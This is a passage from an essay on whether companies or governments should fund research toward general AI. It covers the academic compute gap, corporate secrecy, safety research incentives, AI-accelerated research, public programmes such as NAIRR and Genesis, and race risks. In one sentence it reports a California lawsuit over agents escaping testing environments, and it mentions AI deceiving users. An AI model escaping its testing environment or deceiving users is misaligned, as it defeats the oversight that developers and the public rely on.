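Another worry is that today's methods work mainly where somebody can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One technical reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score. A program is easy to score by running it and a proof by checking it, but nobody can score the choice of a research question until years later, if at all.

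Much of their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The researchers gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the findings. The agent had six days on each question, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors then marked its work as they would a conference submission.

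The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers failed badly, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. It started well, with ideas close to the original authors', but discarded them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. It finished with more than half of its credit unspent.

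The agent also had evidence that its papers were poor. As instructed, it sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and none recommended acceptance. Their reviews listed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agent responded by adding caveats to its findings, but it needed to start again.

These are only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on a single company's model, but both models are now out of date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on the experiment, so their essay isn't independent support for it. A single test also can't show that the chasm is growing, but they plan to repeat it with newer models, which could show this.

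OpenAI's researchers have had mixed experiences with AI agents. In interviews, they complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

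Even if research judgment is the main thing missing, companies have a very strong incentive to work on it, because a system with good judgment would be enormously valuable both as a product and for doing the company's own research. Companies are more likely to neglect research whose benefits they can't keep.

### Who can still work on large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used a database of about 650 notable AI models to measure how far universities had fallen behind companies by the early 2020s. It classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built around 81% in 2022. Even with a government supercomputer, the biggest academic model that learned from unlabelled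 data used less than 1% of the compute of the biggest company model.

The same researchers compared the equipment described in NeurIPS 2021 papers. On average, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. Money was a large part of the reason, but staff mattered too, because someone has to keep thousands of linked chips running, and a doctoral student working alone or in a small group usually can't.

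Universities have since almost disappeared from the count. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies built 87, or 91.6%, companies and universities together built five, and a university alone built one. The list includes models of every size, so the 91.6% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one for large models.

These numbers show who can test an idea at full size. An academic can try a new network design on a small scale, but some ideas that work in small models stop helping in large ones, and only a few companies can find out which. The numbers don't count ideas, because the lab that trains a model gets the credit for it even when it uses a university's method. Under this rule, the University of Montreal would get no credit for attention, which almost every language model depends on.

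### What companies keep secret

Companies are also disclosing less. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020, the number of models with withheld code was about equal to the number with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models.

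Companies were already less open than universities before this. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, they estimated that an all-academic team had about an 81% chance of publishing its code, compared with about 49% for an all-company team. The exact gap is uncertain with only 94 papers, but its direction fits Arrow's argument.

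Research that a company keeps secret has been done, so it isn't neglected, but others can't use it. If four labs each spend $50 million finding the same way to stabilise a training run, they have spent $200 million on a $50 million discovery, and nobody outside the four has it. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell what companies neglect, because a lab may have studied a question thoroughly without telling anyone.

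Companies still benefit from publishing some research. Besiroglu and colleagues list several motives, including recruiting good scientists, impressing investors and preventing a competitor from patenting the same thing. Releasing a model can also get outsiders to test and improve it for free. When OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026, the company gained nothing obvious to sell, and any rival could read the proof. But the result was excellent advertising for the model and revealed very little about how OpenAI had built it. Companies seem much more willing to share their models' discoveries than their own findings about the models.

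### Do companies narrow the subject?

If companies set the direction of the field, researchers might stop exploring anything that doesn't use a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues tested part of this with about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning, from 2012 to 2021. In the abstracts, they counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Where those words became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams was 1.7% lower, and in language modelling it was 2.8% lower.

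This measure is crude because their list of words also includes "size", "memory" and "days", which can appear in an abstract for many other reasons. The pattern also shows that academics do a smaller share of the research in expensive areas, not that the whole field covers fewer topics. For that stronger claim, they rely on a 2020 study by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, citing it for the view that academic research is more diverse and that companies prefer projects that need a lot of computing. Companies can profit from a small improvement in a well-explored area, where an academic would find little new to say.

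Academics also study models that companies built. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The total reached only 65 papers, about 3% of the conference, and few of those researchers could have afforded to train such a model themselves, so this is weak evidence that academics are narrowing their research to follow Google. Even if the share is much larger now, a good deal of that would be because the models work well, since scientists take up successful methods whoever owns them.

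Researchers, as well as research topics, move from universities to companies, which can offer higher salaries, more computing power and data that nobody else has. Joint projects, which have produced about a fifth of large models since 2012, make it easier for academics to move. Besiroglu and colleagues don't count how many have left, so their study can't show how much research universities lost. In Arrow's terms, such moves spread knowledge, and an academic's ideas may reach many more people through a company's product. Universities probably lose more in teaching than in research. A professor who leaves stops training doctoral students, some of whom the companies would have hired, and no single company has much reason to replace that training.

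Chesterman and Loy argue that universities can't compete with corporate laboratories at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracing where results come from and checking that others can reproduce them. They have a point, since it makes no more sense for every university to train a giant language model than for every university to build a particle accelerator. But universities can't check work that companies don't share, and companies withhold more each year. Chesterman and Loy are also mainly concerned with why the public should trust universities, and their advice wouldn't produce a new approach to general AI if one were needed.

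Researchers outside the leading companies can still do useful work cheaply. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several tests and credits careful selection of the training data, though "comparable" is a little generous for at least one test. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while the other models in the comparison scored between 91.3% and 95.7%. The Princeton-led experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is another example of inexpensive research. It provided $3,000 of credit per question, about what a typical OpenAI researcher's agents use in ten hours of work, at list prices.

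Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to provide too little of several kinds of research, including outside scrutiny of large models, safety research, and models for purposes that bring in little money, such as neglected tropical diseases or languages with few speakers. Most of this would make AI safer or more widely useful without making it more general. The exception is exploratory research with uncertain results, especially work that combines ideas from several academic fields. If general AI still needs a discovery, public funding is most likely to produce it through this kind of research.

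### Safety research as a test

Safety research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, are good tests of whether companies neglect work that benefits everyone. If one lab finds a way to stop AI systems deceiving their users, people who never paid that lab will be safer, and its rivals can copy the method. Arrow's argument implies that companies would do very little of this research.

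Companies do a lot of safety and interpretability research. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked, according to EconoTimes. The count is a rough guide to researchers' effort and doesn't show safety's share of the total. Companies also publish interpretability research, which studies why AI systems work, although a company selling a working system was supposed to have no reason to do it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that a single neuron in a network rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job.

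Companies do safety research partly because unsafe AI is bad for the company that makes it. OpenAI linked its extra safety work partly to the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Safety research can also make a product more useful, since customers want a system that does what they ask.

A company should fund more safety research when it would suffer more of the harm itself. Suppose a $100 million project would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If 15% of that harm would fall on the company, through lost customers, repairs and lawsuits, the project saves it $150 million and is worth funding. If only 5% would, the project saves the company $50 million and it has no financial reason to go ahead, although society would still gain ten times the cost. Governments can raise the company's share by suing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least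 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to require safeguards.

One would expect companies to study failures that customers notice and to do less about harms that affect many people slightly or are hard to trace. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of people gradually losing trust in what they read online. They also note that customers can't easily judge how risky an AI system is, which reduces the incentive to make a safe one, and that companies may gain more from being first to market than from another round of tests.

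It is harder to rely on companies for research that embarrasses them. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues published a critical study of the risks of large language models. Wired had reported that one of its authors, a Google employee, lost her job over it. One case can't show how often this happens, and much of what companies publish about their own models is unflattering. But a tenured professor takes less risk in writing such a paper, however much companies spend on safety.

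### When AI does the research

These comparisons all assume that people do the research, but AI is quickly taking on more of it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weighted the tasks by how long people would spend on them, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself, so the exact figure may be imprecise.

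METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was making Anthropic faster. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the increase. If that share is right, Anthropic would have been going at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Nobody knows whether open-ended research has sped up as much.

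Faster research makes companies more willing to pay for basic work. Private investors could then fund some research that once needed a government willing to wait for results. The hypothetical fifteen-year project described earlier cost $1 billion but was worth only $250 million to the company. If AI halved both the cost and the wait, the project would cost $500 million and be worth about $700 million, so the company would fund it.

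But AI doesn't change the share of the value that a company captures. If that share were 5% instead of 20%, the faster and cheaper project would be worth about $175 million to the company, which would still reject it. AI therefore does more to overcome impatience than spillovers. Research that benefits everybody a little would remain neglected unless it became cheap enough for a university or a charity to do alone.

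The answer depends on who has access to coding agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million a year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that use has recently been growing very fast. In October, the median rose by 62% and the 90th percentile slightly more than doubled. OpenAI pays only what the agents cost to run, but a university would have to pay the list price, and few could afford it for a whole department.

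OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. By that estimate, six researchers with the agents are worth ten without them. Universities can pay to use the models that companies release, but at the time they could not buy access to the internal models that produced some of the year's mathematical discoveries.

AI gives labs another reason for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable for a company, but it is also the problem Arrow described in 1962, since the better a lab understands how to speed up research, the more it loses by sharing that knowledge.

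Some work, such as checking results, may become scarcer as AI makes discovery easier. OpenAI released its October mathematics in one day, but people then had to find the sign error and work out which other papers depended on it. A lab will check results it plans to use, but it gains much less from checking a rival's published claims or repeating an old experiment. Universities have traditionally done that work without expecting to sell the results.

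## What could joint public, university and company funding add now?

American private investors put about $780 million a day into AI in 2025. Government funding would hardly change that total, but it can pay for things that companies don't. Current programmes and proposals include funding for shared computing, university research, AI tools for other sciences, and one very large project to build AGI.

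| Programme or proposal | What it buys | Partners | Money | Status in December 2026 | Basic research on AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, US | Access to computing, data and models | National Science Foundation, universities, over 25 companies and nonprofits | $35m over five years for its operations centre | Moving from pilot to permanent service | Some, if researchers apply to do it |
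| Oxford and UCL laboratories, UK | University research on AI | Government and two universities | £60m | Announced in June 2026 | Probably more than the others |
| Genesis Mission, US | AI tools for other sciences | About 20 federal agencies, universities and companies | Over $5bn in commitments | First 278 projects chosen in July 2026 | Hardly any |
| US-China Commission's AGI programme | One national project to build AGI | Government and leading AI companies | No figure | Proposed in November 2024 | Mostly development |
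| "CERN for AI" | One international laboratory | Several governments | Depends on the plan | Proposed | Possibly |

### Shared computing

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, that can lend them computing power and other resources. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the foundation is making it permanent. In September the foundation announced an operations centre, which supercomputer centres in San Diego and Texas will run.

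*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $35 million over five years. The centre will provide a website, training and technical support. It could not buy much computing itself with $7 million a year, which at list prices would pay for a year of coding agents for about twelve typical OpenAI researchers. The computing comes from federal facilities and from those NSF counts as private partners. In August, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

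The NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Its aims include basic AI research and interpretability, so someone with a new theory of general intelligence could apply for computing time, but they would compete with projects in medicine, fusion energy and materials. NAIRR also relies on contributions from companies, which is awkward for a researcher who wants to publish unflattering findings about a partner's model. It can help universities run medium-sized experiments, but not train a model as large as those of the frontier labs.

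### Money for university laboratories

In June 2026, AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London (UCL) received £60 million (roughly $80 million). Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes the funding as "more grassroots-based" because the UK can't match the big technology companies' cash and computing power. OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter averaged about the same amount every thirteen hours.

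That is a poor way to measure the £60 million if the laboratories are looking for ideas instead of training huge models. The same sum would pay for about two centuries of CIFAR's neural-network programme, ignoring inflation and the salaries that universities paid. This kind of grant is also close to what Arrow recommended for basic research. Nobody will be able to judge the results for several years.

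### AI for other sciences

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out the participating agencies' commitments. The first 278 projects share about $293 million of Energy Department money, not the $5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. That averages about $1 million each, although one nuclear energy project gets $60 million.

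Other agencies have said they will contribute most of the rest. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expects to provide over $1.3 billion in the 2027 financial year. Members of a linked consortium have offered more than $800 million, though some of this may be services instead of cash. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI use and cloud credits, which presumably cost Google less than their list price.

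Genesis brings universities and companies together on an unusual scale, with 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories in its first projects. They are working on problems such as chronic disease, the power grid and the design of nuclear weapons parts. None of the challenges the White House lists is to build a general AI system or explain intelligence. The programme therefore adds very little to research on general AI itself, although its work on more efficient chips could make general AI cheaper to develop, and it will give AI companies more customers.

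### One large project

The US-China Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program" would put public money directly into AGI, mostly through companies that already have plenty of investors. The Commission did not say how much the program should cost.

Other people want several countries to build AI together, the way they build particle accelerators at CERN, the European physics laboratory. A 2024 report from the International Center for Future Generations, subtitled *The EU's Seat at the Table*, makes the European case for this. But CERN's budget would cover little frontier AI development. Its largest accelerator cost about $475 million a year to build and over $1 billion a year to operate, or about a week of OpenAI's operating losses.

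A laboratory with that budget could do good research on medium-sized models and publish everything. To compete with the frontier labs, it would need many times more money and a treaty about who controls the result. It would also have to keep secrets while employing staff from many countries. As of 2025, no government or international organisation was known to be running a frontier AGI project, according to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025).

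### The American policy change of July 2026

The American government has also been reconsidering who should do publicly funded research. In the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser, argues that agencies should favour individual scientists over "legacy institutions", such as established universities. He recommends fellowships that researchers can take with them when they move, longer grants, and temporary research teams outside universities. He also likes "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer support a proposal that a committee would reject. Golden tickets might have helped the people working on neural networks in 2004.

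Kratsios presents the report as a successor to one from 1945 by Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office. In *A New Endless Frontier*, the American policy group SCSP (2026) sums up Bush's plan as a division of labour in which the government pays, universities discover and industry applies. Bush wanted a new foundation that would fund universities steadily and let them run their own research. Its budget would rise from $33.5 million to $122.5 million over five years. SCSP thinks this division of labour worked well after the war, but that its premise no longer holds because companies now have the most advanced tools.

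The change in spending is large. Kratsios estimates that American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as the government and higher education combined. He points out that the transistor and the transformer came from company laboratories, but he doesn't discuss how much AT&T's protected monopoly helped pay for the transistor.

In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) objects that Bush's division of labour never described American practice. When federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, most of it went to development. Even now, less than 10% of the research in the government's own laboratories is basic. Kratsios partly agrees, calling the old model a simplification even in its own time.

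Donovan's more useful point is that companies mostly fund basic research close to their own plans, such as work on AI and quantum computing. Businesses now fund a third of American basic research, up from 19% in 2000. But a company would have had little reason to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, before anyone knew that it could lead to obesity drugs. By this reasoning, AI needs public money less than biology or astronomy does. The exceptions would be AI questions that no company's product depends on.

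Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, reached a similar conclusion in a memo to federal agencies. They want a larger share of research money to go to foundational work, but say Genesis should not crowd into "subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". Their priorities include algorithms and cryptography in computer science and the neural basis of thinking in biology, but they don't mention general intelligence in either list.

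Giving basic research a larger share of an agency's budget may not give it more money. Kratsios told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If an agency's budget falls by 10%, the share going to basic research has to rise from, say, 30% to just over 33% to keep the amount the same.

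It is also too early to say how much universities will lose. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes a move away from them, but they make up about two-fifths of the institutions in the first Genesis projects. That share doesn't show how the money is divided.

### China's mix of public and private money

In China, the state invests in AI companies alongside private investors. State guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz, citing Stanford's AI Index. That is about a fifth of the $912 billion the funds put into all industries up to 2023. The AI funding averages around $7 billion a year, whereas American private investors put $184 billion into AI in less than eight months of 2025.

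Guidance funds usually buy stakes in companies, which makes them more like patient investors than research councils. They can help a company that has to wait a long time for income. They do much less for research that mainly benefits people outside the company, because an investor still wants the company to earn something.

The Chinese state also supports institutes that work directly on general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who had left a professorship in Los Angeles. Zhu doubts that training language models on ever more text will produce general intelligence. He wants systems that can learn from little data and set their own goals. Supporters of public funding say companies neglect alternatives like this. So far, though, China's best-known models have come from companies such as DeepSeek.

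By March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind Anthropic's best, by the AI Index's measure. State funding is only one possible explanation for how small the gap was. American companies accuse Chinese labs of training their models on the output of American ones, though they haven't published evidence of how much this helped.

### Could money alone finish the job?

A very large project makes sense only if researchers already know what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas illustrate this with nuclear physics in their 2020 workshop paper, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. Even if the US had spent 40% of its national income on the subject in 1932, it probably would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature, and nobody could yet divide the work into engineering problems.

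Levin and Maas call the number of problems that people can work on at the same time the "surface area" of a project. When it is small, progress depends on a few people having ideas one after another, and hiring thousands more won't help much. When it is large enough, the field reaches a "runway", where a huge effort could finish the project within a few years. In 2020, they thought that AGI probably had a runway ahead but had not reached it. They also considered that the field might already be on the runway, or that AGI might come from one last cheap discovery without a runway.

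They based their idea of a huge effort on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4% of American national income a year at its peak. That share was worth $80 billion in 2020 and would be roughly $125 billion now. One company's spending is now close to that scale, although they expected only a few rich governments to be able to afford a sprint towards AGI. OpenAI's revenue and losses imply costs of $23.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $94 billion a year, though some of that paid for serving customers.

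They also suggested that a sprint would need at least ten times the resources of existing projects. Ten times OpenAI's current costs would be $940 billion a year, almost five times all federal spending on research and development. A government could still take over or combine existing projects, but it would struggle to outspend them tenfold.

The table applies their six signs of a runway to the evidence at the end of 2026.

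| Sign that money could finish the job | Present evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers have a list of smaller problems that together would produce AGI | Partial. They can name weaknesses, such as long-term memory, but disagree about what AGI is |
| They know how performance depends on money, data and computing | Partial. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not how general it will be |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent | Mixed. Labs spend heavily on chips but also compete hard for a few researchers |
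| They can try several approaches at once | Mixed. There are many labs, but most rely on large language models |
| They can test ideas quickly | Good for mathematics and programming, poor for choosing research questions |
| Well-informed people act as if a runway exists | Strong. Companies are raising and spending record sums |

The last sign was strong evidence in 2020, when no AI lab had even several billion dollars a year. Levin and Maas reasoned that rich technology companies would have paid much more if AGI were within reach. By the same reasoning, today's spending suggests that AGI is within reach, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020 because investors can now profit from coding tools and chat assistants even if AGI is decades away.

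If general AI needs only more money, I expect private investors to pay for most of the work. If it still needs several discoveries, a huge project would be premature, as DARPA's was in 1983, and if it needs one inexpensive idea, such a project would be mostly unnecessary. In either of these last two cases, a government would do better to support many researchers with different ideas. A public Manhattan Project therefore needs a justification other than a shortage of money, such as secrecy, public control or fear of a rival.

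### Where small sums could matter

Small grants could pay for many attempts. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to each of 100 research groups, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding an important new method. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each group's chance is only 0.1%, that falls to about 10%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the grants would total $100 million, which is about what American private investors put into AI every three hours.

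Checking other people's results also costs much less than training a frontier model. Kratsios notes that AI has made it much cheaper to generate results but not to verify them, and wants agencies to reward researchers who replicate influential work. One million dollars would cover the $3,000 model allowance for more than 300 tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, but not the computing for the experiments or the reviewers' time.

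Shared data could be another good use of public money. Scientists often abandon records of failed experiments because nobody pays them to tidy them up and publish them. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to change that. As with the Protein Data Bank, no company has much reason to build a collection that its rivals could also use.

Some useful data can't be published. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, suggests that NAIRR run a few small projects in which hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records. Each hospital would train the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the model, which the project would combine. An attacker can sometimes recover private details from those changes, so the hospitals would need further protection. Klosowski runs a business in this area and has an interest in the idea. The projects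 would mostly improve medical AI, but they are a good example of something that no hospital or company could do alone.

Companies might also share the cost of research that all of them need. Kratsios cites EUV LLC, a consortium that worked with American national laboratories on making chips with extreme ultraviolet light. If four AI labs need the same $50 million discovery, each could pay $12.5 million. They would probably agree to this for safety tests or security, but not for a training method that might put one of them ahead. Sharing the cost also doesn't guarantee that the funders' country will benefit. American laboratories worked on extreme ultraviolet chipmaking, but the Dutch company ASML became the only maker of the machines.

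### Would public money replace private money?

A grant achieves little if a company would have paid for the same work. For example, $100 million of government spending on AI research adds only $10 million of research if companies would have funded 90% of it anyway, but $90 million if they would have funded 10%.

New funding can also displace private research by raising the price of scarce resources, such as expert researchers. If a public laboratory hires 50 experts from frontier labs, it mainly moves their work. That can still be worthwhile if they now publish what they find, but it doesn't increase the total number of experts. Training doctoral students does increase it, although that takes years.

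European evidence from Evgenidis and colleagues suggests that public research money increases AI patenting overall, but this is an average across many kinds of research. A grant to a frontier lab today could have a very different effect. Kratsios and Vought sensibly propose that an agency wanting to spend much more on later-stage development explain why the work would not happen without federal support. Training another large language model would usually fail that test, while repeating published experiments or pursuing an unpopular theory of intelligence would usually pass.

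### Can officials choose the right approach?

Officials may also choose badly, as they did with the large programmes of the 1980s, and private investors made some of the same mistakes. A country is safer if many funders decide separately, because a good idea then needs support from only one of them.

For this reason, how a government chooses projects may matter more than how much it spends. The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would give political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, the final say over research grants. Thousands of scientists object. According to Kovac, Kratsios replied that the present system produces too few groundbreaking ideas and that awards will still depend on merit. Americans had a similar argument in the 1940s, when Bush wanted scientists to run the new foundation and Senator Harley Kilgore wanted it to answer to elected officials.

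Kilgore had a point, since taxpayers should have some say in how the government spends their money. Elected officials can reasonably decide how much to spend on AI and for what purpose, but they are much less likely to know which kind of neural network will work. Oddly, the same administration wants both golden tickets, which would spread that decision among more people, and the proposed rule, which would leave it with fewer.

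### Should public money hasten general AI?

General AI could bring large benefits, including new medicines, and supporters of joint funding often assume that getting it sooner would be good. But Naudé and Dimitri feared that competitors in a race would be careless, and a government that joins the race could make this worse.

Levin and Maas describe how this might happen between countries. Two governments might both prefer to develop AGI slowly and carefully rather than race. But once one believes that a huge project could succeed, it may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" and start at once. Its rival then has to assume the same. A public Manhattan Project intended to win a race could therefore start one, even if neither country wanted AGI for military purposes.

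Even a fairly small increase in risk can outweigh the benefit of speed. Suppose that getting AGI a year earlier is worth $1 trillion, but that racing raises the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected loss is also $1 trillion, which cancels the gain. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks the extra risk is much smaller would reach a different conclusion.

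The usual objection to holding back is that a less careful country could build general AI first. Levin and Maas take this risk seriously, and worry that an authoritarian government could secretly rush to build it. They suggest that countries develop shared ways of measuring how close the field is to general AI, so that each has less reason to guess what the others are doing. This would cost very little compared with a race, but it would be difficult now because the labs keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

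Most current public programmes are too small to have much effect on when general AI arrives. Even the $5 billion for Genesis is less than 2% of what American private investors put into AI in 2025, and little of it is for general AI. Basic research could be an exception, because a small grant that leads to a missing idea could bring general AI forward by years. Funders who fear this can give priority to safety, security and checking results, though a better understanding of how AI systems work may also help companies build more capable ones.

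On balance, getting AGI sooner looks like a poor reason to spend public money on it. Companies already have strong incentives to hurry, and many of the benefits Genesis is meant to deliver could come from existing AI. Public money would be better spent on research that makes AI safer or easier to understand, provided companies aren't already doing enough of it.

### Who would own the result?

A government may care more about who controls general AI than about when it arrives. Bostrom proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing general AI. Several companies could compete, or one could take the lead. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

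In one version, a single American company has three kinds of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone can buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept common safety rules can buy the others. No country may own more than a set limit, such as 20%. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the company will have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

He also argues that this could be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96. The share ownership figure is partly a guess and the difference is small, so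 this is a modest advantage. Most people own no shares and would depend on governments, pension funds or charities to invest for them.

Anthropic's stock-market debut in November put part of Bostrom's proposal into practice by letting many more people own shares in a frontier lab. But in 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #132 Part 2* that other parts were missing, including stronger company governance and a government framework for responsible development. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the proposal, but he thinks it is worth comparing with the alternatives because it could start quickly and relies on familiar property laws.

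Wider ownership could slightly change which research gets funded. Someone with shares in every frontier lab loses less when one lab's discovery helps another, so they might be less reluctant to fund research that other labs can use. Governments that invest for the long term might also wait longer for returns. But discoveries that mainly benefit people outside the labs would still bring shareholders little income, so somebody else would have to pay for them.
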